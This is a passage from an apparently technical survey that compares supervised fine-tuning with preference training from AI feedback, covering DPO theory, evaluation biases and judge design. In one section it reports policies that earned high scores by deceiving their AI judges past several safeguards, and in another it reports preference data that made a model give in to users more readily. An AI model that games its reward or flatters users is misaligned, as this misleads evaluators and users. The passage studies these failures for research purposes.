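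Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that this remains approximately true throughout training, apart from an added KL penalty, if $\beta$ is small and the policy keeps generating fresh rejected answers. They tested the result on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available fine-tuned Llama model, using high-scoring answers to prompts from UltraFeedback. The model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of AlpacaEval, rose from 12.7 to 35.8 with further SFT on these answers and to 37.6 with DPO. On a smaller dataset, SFT reached 18.7 and DPO reached 19.0.

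Sharma and colleagues' pairs nearly meet these conditions when GPT-4 is the teacher. GPT-4 presumably preferred its own answer to the student's in most pairs, and $\beta$ was small. Their finding that feedback added little to strong SFT may therefore reflect this way of building pairs more than AI feedback in general. But the approximation can't explain why, with GPT-3.5 as teacher, similar pairs raised Mistral 7B more than 14 points above SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. GPT-4 may often have preferred the student's answer there. Also, because the rejected answers came from the starting checkpoint and not from the changing policy, the second term no longer averages to zero after the first updates.

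SFT's performance as a baseline also depends on the preferred answers it is trained on. Pan and colleagues added answers from Mistral models to UltraFeedback and kept the one that a strong reward model scored highest. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports much worse results for SFT on UltraFeedback's ordinary preferred answers, which are only the better of those available, as in the similar *Zephyr* baseline. SFT left Mistral 7B with AlpacaEval win rates below 2%, with or without the length correction, while DPO reached 9% on one measure and 17% on the other.

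### Preference pairs made from weak answers

Later work challenges the idea that imitation is the better use of a strong model. It begins from the observation that a preference pair can be useful even if both answers are poor. Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

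$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula depends on how much more often an answer appears among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. Suppose the starting policy answers 80% of some set of questions correctly, the model that writes the preferred answers 60%, and the model that writes the rejected answers 40%. SFT on the preferred answers would pull the policy down towards 60%. Under the formula, with $\beta = 1$ for simplicity, the odds of a correct answer would rise from 4:1 to 9:1, so the policy would reach 90%. If the labels were swapped, it would fall to 64%.

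Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this effect in language models. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer written by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, then trained two Llama models on the rest. SFT on the preferred answers made both models worse, while DPO on the pairs made both slightly better. In another experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model. It improved a little, even though the data contained no answers better than those it could already write.

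A toy experiment shows the effect more dramatically. Llama 3.2 3B normally puts about 6 bold section headings in an answer. After SFT on answers with 3 headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs that favoured 3 headings over 2, it averaged 81, and almost every word became a heading. The model had learned to add more headings, and nothing in the pairs indicated how many were too many.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe in which GPT-4o scores answers from much larger models, at a cost of about $10,000. They replaced these data with pairs in which the answer from Qwen 2.5 3B was always preferred to the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on these pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original data raised it to 63.0. The 3B model itself averages only 57.5.

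This method picks the winning answer by model size instead of using a judge, so it is evidence for preference training and only indirectly for AI feedback. When GPT-4o labelled the same pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and the model trained on its labels scored 62.9. For these pairs, the judge's labels worked about as well as the size rule.

Geng and colleagues' results on SFT seem to conflict with Sharma and colleagues', but the difference may come from the models they started with. Geng and colleagues started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT. SFT helped only when the teacher was stronger than that model, and even SFT on answers from Qwen 2.5 72B helped less than DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model. As Geng and colleagues point out, Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained to imitate answers by people and GPT-4o, which may have left less to gain from further SFT. Sharma and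 colleagues started with pre-trained models, which had much more to gain from imitation.

Strong answers can also make bad preference pairs. When the 72B model's answers were preferred to those of the 32B or 14B model, DPO left the policy worse than the starting checkpoint. The probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because the policy learns to avoid good answers.

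Pan and colleagues disagree with Geng and colleagues about which part of a preference pair matters most. Starting from the same Tülu checkpoint, Pan and colleagues found that better preferred answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7 to 9 points when the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers stayed about the same. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred answers identical raised the score by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Geng and colleagues saw little benefit from better preferred answers once those answers matched the policy's own level.

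The choice of evaluation may explain some of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues gained at most 3 points from better preferred answers on MMLU and GSM8K, which test knowledge and arithmetic with fixed answers. Similar tests make up most of Geng and colleagues' average. Geng and colleagues found that widening the quality gap between paired answers stops helping beyond about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Pan and colleagues' pairs may already have been past that point, though they measured quality on a different scale.

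### Olmo 3 and its successors

The Allen Institute for AI used paired answers from a stronger and a weaker model to train Olmo 3 Think, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and a rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B. On a 7B development checkpoint, further SFT on the preferred answers lowered the score on all ten benchmarks, while DPO on the pairs raised the average score.

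| Experiment | Measure | Start | SFT on preferred answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, answers from weaker models | Average of 8 benchmarks | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, own answers over a 3B model's | Average of 8 benchmarks | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B, answers from a 32B model over a 0.6B model's | Average of 10 benchmarks | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
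| Pan and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B, high-scoring answers over the policy's own | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 |

The Olmo 3 result is surprising because Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, well above the student. Olmo 3's developers conjecture that Qwen's answers were still worse than the student's earlier SFT data, which came partly from larger reasoning models. Filtering may also have contributed, since the developers checked many of the SFT answers for correctness but describe no such check for the preferred answers in the pairs. Further imitation may therefore not help, even when the teacher has better benchmark scores.

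DPO's gains were uneven. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, it fell from 79.7 to 75.2. A further stage of reinforcement learning recovered the loss on IFEval. In this stage, programs checked most of the answers, and an AI judge scored general chat. Applied to the SFT checkpoint without DPO, this stage raised the average score from 70.1 to 71.9. When it followed DPO, the average reached 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run.

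The pairs also had a side effect that benchmark averages did not show. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied Olmo 3 Instruct, a sister model whose DPO data include pairs from the same two sizes of Qwen3. They asked the model factual questions that it could answer, then objected to the correct answer. The SFT checkpoint gave in 12% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 32%. SFT on the same preferred answers raised the rate by less than half as much.

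The cause seems to be the difference between the two Qwen models, since the 32B model gave in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model. DPO on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies on different pairs of models. The log ratio of each pair's rates explained 76% of the variation in the policies' rates, as expected if DPO learns from the ratio of the two models' distributions.

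Blank and colleagues found no example in the data of a model wrongly giving in to a user, so reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Pairs that GPT-4.1 had chosen from the answers of 23 models caused a much smaller increase. A judge that chooses among many models' answers is less likely to pass on the habits of one model, which is an advantage over labelling by size.

Some failures of preference training have more mundane causes. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the Olmo 3 Think pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint. A mechanism for spreading tokens evenly among the sub-networks was changing the main sub-network for 54% of tokens. After the developers turned it off, the main sub-network changed for only 5% of tokens,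 and DPO improved the answers while preserving the model's reasoning ability.

### The same model as teacher and judge, again

The delta learning experiments mostly don't use a judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closer to Sharma and colleagues' test, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as both teacher and judge for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers sampled two answers per prompt from the 7B model, had the 72B model score them and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. In one version, the judge gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 100. In another, it scored each answer on every item of a checklist for the prompt, and small programs helped with the items they could verify.

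| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| SFT on the 72B model's answers | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| DPO, plain scores | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| DPO, checklist scores | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks test whether answers meet the constraints in a prompt, and the other two compare general answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Imitating the 72B model lowered all five scores. Training on its plain feedback also lowered them all, but usually by less, while training on its checklist feedback raised them all. In both senses of "worse", the result therefore depended on how the judge gave its feedback.

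On AlpacaEval without the length adjustment, SFT raised the win rate from 33.5% to 36.1%, while plain feedback lowered it to 28.8%. This is the measure closest to the one Sharma and colleagues used, and the only one here on which SFT clearly beat plain feedback. Their ranking of the two methods may therefore depend partly on the evaluation.

The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, like the Tülu and Olmo checkpoints, had already been through extensive post-training. When the researchers started from the pre-trained Qwen2.5-7B instead, the model trained with SFT on real chatbot conversations from WildChat met all of a prompt's constraints 55.8% of the time on FollowBench. The model trained with checklist feedback did so 51.7% of the time, although it beat the SFT model on the other four benchmarks.

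Preference training may also add little after careful SFT. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three assessors compared a model trained on curated answers with one also trained on curated preference pairs. The second model did somewhat better, but the difference was statistically inconclusive. The assessors called 36.4% of the comparisons a tie and reached no majority on a quarter of the prompts.

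Together, the later experiments support a narrower version of Sharma and colleagues' conclusion. When a model has had little post-training, training it on a stronger model's answers usually helps at least as much as training it on the stronger model's plain preferences. After the model has trained extensively on good answers, more imitation can harm it, but preferences can still help if the pairs or the scoring are well designed.

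### When there is no stronger teacher

A developer training the most capable model available has no better model to imitate, and human experts may be too expensive or may not know the answer. The developer can still test whether feedback made the policy worse than its starting checkpoint, but not whether imitating a stronger model would have worked better. The feedback has to come from a judge that recognises good answers more reliably than the policy writes them, or from a comparison with weaker models.

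Geng and colleagues analyse the second possibility in a much simpler setting, logistic regression, where each model is a vector that sorts inputs into two classes. A model's accuracy depends on its cosine similarity to the correct vector, which is 1 for a perfect model. Let this be $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the model whose labels the student learns to prefer and $\alpha_r$ for the model whose labels it learns to reject. With a suitable learning rate and enough dimensions, training very probably improves the student if

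$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0$$

$s$ measures how closely the difference between the two models' errors aligns with the student's errors. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and $s$ is close to zero, so even two models weaker than the student can improve the student. Real language models often share training data and may also share errors, which would make $s$ larger.

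The useful signal also shrinks as the student improves. With a gap of 0.1 between the two models, the first term is 0.075 for a student at 0.5 but about 0.01 for a student at 0.95, where a small overlap in errors would cancel it. The language-model experiments suggest a similar limit for models far below the student. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer Qwen 2.5 1.5B's responses to the 0.5B model's raised its average by 2.1 points, while training it to prefer the 3B model's responses to the 1.5B's raised it by 6.2 points.

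## How the trained models are compared

The ranking of two trained models can depend on how researchers measure them. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, for example, SFT's lead over plain feedback on AlpacaEval disappeared after an adjustment for length. Every common measurement has biases like this, some favouring SFT and others favouring RLAIF.

### Win rates and average scores

For open-ended answers, the usual measurement is a win rate from an AI evaluator. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and is also the evaluator. It sees the baseline answer and the tested model's answer in random order, and the win rate is the average probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. Arena-Hard uses a similar method with 500 harder questions, but its evaluator first writes its own answer and then chooses one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one model to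 a clear win for the other.

A win rate measures how often the evaluator prefers a model's answers, and mostly ignores by how much. An average score can therefore rank the same two models the other way round. Suppose an SFT model writes answers worth 7 out of 10 on 80% of prompts and 1 out of 10 on the rest, while a policy trained with AI feedback scores 6 every time. An evaluator that recognises these scores perfectly would produce the following results:

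| Measure | SFT model | Policy trained with AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Win rate against each other | 80% | 20% |
| Win rate against a baseline that always scores 5 | 80% | 100% |
| Win rate against a baseline that always scores 6.5 | 80% | 0% |

The choice of baseline alone can reverse the ranking. Sharma and colleagues note that one very bad answer can greatly lower an average score but has a limited effect on a win rate. They also expect that preference training with a small $\beta$ may produce less varied answers than SFT does. If so, SFT may have done better on the win rates they used than it would have on average scores.

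### Preference for longer answers

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model could raise its win rate just by writing more. They compared a GPT-4 preview model's standard answers with those it gave when asked to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons with the standard ones, and the detailed answers won 64.3%.

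Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. It fits a logistic regression to the evaluator's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline and $x$ the instruction. The $\theta$ terms represent each model's general strength, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Dubois and colleagues get the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions.

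For example, suppose two models are equally strong, $\phi_m$ is 0.8, and the tested model's answers are one standard deviation longer. The length term adds 0.61 to the log odds and raises the win rate from 50% to 65%. The correction brings the win rate back to 50%.

With the correction, the GPT-4 model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the different instructions. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is not conclusive ($p = 0.07$). Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

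Length matters especially when comparing SFT with RLAIF, because preference training often lengthens answers. When Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to the leaderboard, the models that fell the most places were open models with preference training. One was a Mistral model trained with DPO, with each answer selected as the best of 16 samples. Its answers were more than twice as long as those of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It led that version by 34.9% to 15.8% before the correction, but afterwards the two were nearly level, at 30.0% and 30.2%.

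*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the length correction needs both long and short answers from each model. If a policy's answers are always longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the length term is nearly constant, and the regression can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. A policy that has learned to write at length on every prompt may have this problem.

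The correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that compared well with baseline answers of similar length. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and estimated 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ reduced this to 12.2%. A longer answer may also be better because it includes something the user needs, so equal length is not always the right standard. Reporting both win rates and the average length shows readers how much the result depends on correcting for length.

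### Evaluators that favour their own answers or their students

Researchers have often reported that language models prefer their own answers to other models' answers. This preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better, and a weak evaluator misjudges other models' answers as well as its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where an evaluator's own answer was the worse of two. They replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent, and checked whether the evaluator was less likely to choose the replacement than its own answer.

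Across 37,448 comparisons, ordinary evaluation errors accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remaining self-preference was larger in some of the bigger models. On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own inferior answers a 22.3% chance of being better, about 12 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. The gap was 4.9 points for the 7B version and roughly zero for the smallest ones. In a test on news summaries, GPT-4 was more lenient towards other models' inferior summaries than towards its own.

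An evaluator model's preference for its own outputs may not change how models rank. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large evaluate the same five models. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against the GPT-4 baseline, while the other two evaluators gave it 32.7% and 28.2%, but all three ranked the five models in the same order.

A more serious problem for SFT baselines is that an evaluator may favour models trained on its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then evaluated the fine-tuned models in pairs.

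Li and colleagues' leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher evaluates it with its average win rate across both teachers. The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. If both teachers were equally biased and the students equally good, each teacher would prefer its own student 62% of the time, so changing the evaluator would reverse the result. However, the students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage, so the size of the bias depends on the models.

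Li and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiment with DPO. They first fine-tuned the model on human-written answers, then trained it on each evaluator's preferences between pairs of answers. The leakage score was only 5.2%, which corresponds to 53% in the same symmetrical case. An evaluator that was also the teacher for SFT and the judge for DPO may therefore favour the SFT model much more than the DPO model.

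Leakage could account for Sharma and colleagues' main result, SFT's lead of about 6 points over DPO for Mistral 7B, although Li and colleagues used different models and compared the students directly with each other. Using the judge as evaluator should also have helped DPO, and the results don't show which bias was larger.

Using an evaluator from the same model family as the teacher reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro evaluated the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the leakage score was 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%.

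Recognition does not seem to explain why the evaluators favoured their students, since the evaluators identified their students' answers only about as well as by guessing. A small classifier, however, correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a different style, the leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from style that students pick up from their teachers.

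### Checkable answers and judged style

Some benchmarks use tasks whose results a program can check, such as solving a mathematics problem or staying within a word limit. These benchmarks do not depend on an evaluator's taste, but they leave out much of what people want from an assistant. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model that an AI evaluator rates highly also does well on tasks with known answers.

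The comparison starts with the scores of eight leading models on four benchmarks. HELM and LiveBench, which use known answers, had a correlation of 0.94. Arena-Hard, which uses an AI evaluator, had a correlation of only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the two kinds of benchmark clearly ranked the models differently.

Feuer and colleagues asked the evaluator to compare answers on five criteria as well as overall, to find out what it was rewarding. Across the models they tested, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score. The average for correctness was 0.88, for safety 0.73 and for conciseness 0.11. Style predicted the overall score almost perfectly for all four evaluators they used, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

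These correlations do not prove that style caused the verdicts, because an evaluator might choose an answer first and then give it a high style score. Feuer and colleagues therefore altered the answers of a high-scoring model and measured how much its Arena-Hard score fell. Changing an important fact in each answer reduced the score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic reduced it by 96%. The changes differ in size, since the first affects a single claim and the second affects the whole answer, but an evaluator that mainly checked facts should have penalised the errors more heavily.

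Feuer and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on three public datasets, each with and without a DPO stage on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, so this compares SFT alone with SFT followed by AI feedback. Their own benchmark, SOS-Bench, combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers.

| Training | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
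|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Tülu data | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| The same, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| SFT on Magpie data | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| The same, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| SFT on UltraChat data | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| The same, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

Preference training clearly improved Arena-Hard scores with all three datasets. However, it reduced knowledge each time, had no clear effect on instruction following, and substantially improved safety only for the Magpie model. The Magpie model with DPO had by far the best Arena-Hard score and the Tülu model without DPO had the worst, but the Tülu model did better on the other three measures.

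The choice of SFT data mattered more than DPO on the tests with known answers. Instruction following varied by 7 points between SFT datasets, while DPO changed it by at most 2. Across a wider set of models, Feuer and colleagues found that larger SFT datasets generally led to better results and that a narrow range of prompts led to worse ones. They tested the preference stage only with UltraFeedback and small models, so better preference data might have a larger effect. Some alternatives outperformed DPO, but none improved on SFT in all three areas.

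### Human raters

People are the obvious alternative to an AI evaluator, at least when the aim is to please users. Their judgments can differ from the AI's. In *AlpacaFarm*, one PPO policy beat SFT when an AI judged the outputs but not when people did.

Human ratings share some of these weaknesses. Crowdworkers often prefer longer answers, and casual users may not check facts. Dubois and colleagues use Chatbot Arena's votes to validate their length correction, but call them a "silver standard" because voters may reward surface features. In Feuer and colleagues' comparison, Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.81 with Arena-Hard but at less than 0.7 with the benchmarks that use known answers. An AI evaluator can therefore predict human votes well and still judge correctness poorly.

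A small set of human ratings can help correct an AI evaluator. Li and colleagues collected human judgements on pairs of answers in which one came from a student of GPT-4, and used them to measure GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other model. Changing the evaluator's prompt to counter the bias did not help, but calibrating its scores on a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

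### Reference judges and panels

Reinforcement learning needs a further check, because the policy may learn to exploit the errors of the judge used in training. Researchers therefore often score the policy's outputs with a stronger model as well, called the reference judge. If the training judge's scores rise while the reference judge's scores fall, the policy has probably learned something that only the training judge rewards.

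A panel of judges from different model families reduces the influence of any one model's preferences. Roytburg and colleagues used the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as their standard for open-ended tasks. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), a study of self-preference, describes a similar panel and a manual check of 283 of the panel's decisions. Mahmoud and colleagues also drew their judges from different model families.

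The benefit of a majority vote depends on the judges making different mistakes. If three judges each err independently on 20% of comparisons, their majority errs on about 10%, but if they all make the same mistakes, it still errs on 20%. In all four of Feuer and colleagues' evaluators, style was almost perfectly linked to the overall verdict, which suggests that models from several companies share some mistakes.

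In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of a reference judge failing. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the standard of quality and had it score about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, which they learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning.

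Liu and colleagues first tested the judges in the usual way, by measuring their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of 738 examples, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They then used the judges' scores as rewards to train three small instruction-tuned models with GRPO. The reference judge evaluated the trained models on 1,000 new prompts.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' final scores from the reference judge |
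|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 89.34 | High |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, without imitation stage | 85.99 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 85.94 | High |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, without imitation stage | 85.10 | Low |

Agreement on the fixed test did not predict how well the policies would score. Two judges with almost identical agreement, 85.94 and 85.99, led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement in the table led to poor results. This is probably because the test used answers from existing models. During training, a policy can start giving answers that are rare or absent in the test, and its final score depends on how the judge rates them.

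Overall agreement also doesn't distinguish between types of error. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of grading instructions for judging whether an AI agent had completed a task. Their overall agreement with the true outcomes did not differ significantly, but one set passed 17.3% of failed attempts and the other 11.5%. That gap comes from only three cases, so it is only an illustration. But false positives matter more in training than overall agreement suggests, because they reward the policy for failed attempts.

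The full reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem, going by the reference judge's scores. The Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge also did very well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the evaluator. It scored 89.6% in creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and not far below OpenAI's o3. Another Llama policy, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

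When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that both policies had achieved these scores by deceiving the judges. The first policy used the same strategy consistently in more than 100 examples that they inspected. The judges' instructions already warned about answers written to manipulate the score, and several attempts to strengthen the instructions did not help.

Several common safeguards failed to detect the deception. The reference judge was much larger than the training judges and was not used directly in policy training. Arena-Hard had different prompts, a different evaluator and a different scoring format, and its correction for style reduced the second policy's creative-writing score only from 99.2% to 90.8%. But the judges were not fully independent, because the training judges were trained on the reference judge's reasoning, and the reference judge and GPT-4.1 both came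 from OpenAI. An evaluator from another company might have detected the deception, but the experiment did not test this.

This kind of failure biases the comparison towards RLAIF. In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly tries new answers and is rewarded for those that score well, so it can learn to mislead the judge. SFT on a teacher's ordinary answers doesn't include this search. If Liu and colleagues had included an SFT baseline, it might well have scored far lower on Arena-Hard while giving users better answers.

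### What a fair comparison reports

For a fair comparison, both methods should have equal resources, including the same prompts and starting model. The report should include the resources used to produce answers, labels and samples, as well as the tuning effort. Computation is harder to equalise because reinforcement learning generates and scores new answers throughout training. With a reasoning judge, scoring can take at least as much computation as the policy itself.

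The report should also give the names and versions of the teacher and judge, and whether the baselines included SFT on the judge's own answers. The evaluator should come from a different model family than the teacher and the judge. If no fully independent evaluator is available, a second one with different connections to the trained models can at least show whether the ranking changes. Tests with known answers and human review of a sample of outputs protect against errors that AI evaluators share.

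Every win rate should appear with the average answer length, and preferably with results before and after a length correction. The distribution of scores is also useful when some failures matter much more than others, because a win rate can hide a small number of very bad answers.

Several training runs with different random seeds are needed to show whether a difference between models would recur. Sharma and colleagues report standard errors for their win rates, but these reflect the limited number of test prompts, not the variation between training runs. They say the cost of repeatedly collecting teacher data limited their ability to report that variation.

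Finally, the report should explain how the researchers chose the checkpoint they tested. Sharma and colleagues trained most SFT models for nine epochs, evaluated them every three epochs and reported the best checkpoint. If researchers choose using the test prompts, they partly select for luck. With three equally good checkpoints and independent errors of 1.7 points, the best result would be about 1.4 points too high on average. For their PPO runs, Sharma and colleagues chose by training reward, which avoids using the test prompts but can select the checkpoint that exploits the reward model most. A safer method is to choose SFT and RLAIF checkpoints by the same rule, with a separate evaluator and separate prompts.

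## Why training can fall short even when the judge is right

Even if a judge grades every answer correctly, training on its feedback can produce a worse model than imitating a strong teacher would, and sometimes a worse model than the starting checkpoint. One reason is that, under the training objective, the judge grades only answers that the policy produces.

### The best policy the objective allows

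The standard objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, and its best possible policy has a simple formula. For a single prompt $x$, let

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. With this expression in place of the reward, the objective becomes

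$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second penalizes differing from $\pi^*$ and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this formula. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the starting checkpoint as a prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior.

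Each answer's new probability is therefore its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 55 when $\beta$ is 0.25. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

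Suppose the answers to some prompt have true grades from 1 to 5 and the reward equals the grade. The table shows how often each model gives an answer of each grade. The formula gives the frequencies for the trained policies.

| Model | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 40% | 35% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 1.90 |
| Teacher | 0% | 5% | 25% | 45% | 25% | 3.90 |
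| Trained policy, $\beta = 1$ | 10% | 25% | 39% | 26% | 0% | 2.81 |
| Trained policy, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1% | 8% | 32% | 59% | 0% | 3.49 |
| Trained policy, $\beta = 0.25$ | 0% | 0% | 7% | 93% | 0% | 3.93 |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy closes less than half the gap to the teacher. At $\beta = 0.25$ it narrowly passes the teacher's average, but its average cannot exceed 4, however small $\beta$ becomes, because the checkpoint never wrote a grade 5 answer. Compared directly, this last policy and the teacher would each win 28% of the time and tie the rest of the time. These results assume that the judge is correct. If it were faulty, the same formula would increase the probability of whatever answers the judge overrates.

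The comparison favors SFT in one respect, because it assumes that a model trained on the teacher's answers becomes as good as the teacher. A weaker model usually doesn't. If the trained model wrote like the teacher only half the time and like the checkpoint otherwise, its average would be 2.90, well below that of the policy with $\beta = 0.5$.

The exact zero is also a simplification, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum then also gives every answer some probability. In theory, a tiny probability can be enough for training to make an answer common. If the checkpoint gave a grade 5 answer 0.1% of the time, with that 0.1% taken from its grade 1 answers, the optimum at $\beta = 0.25$ would give a grade 5 answer half the time and average 4.47.

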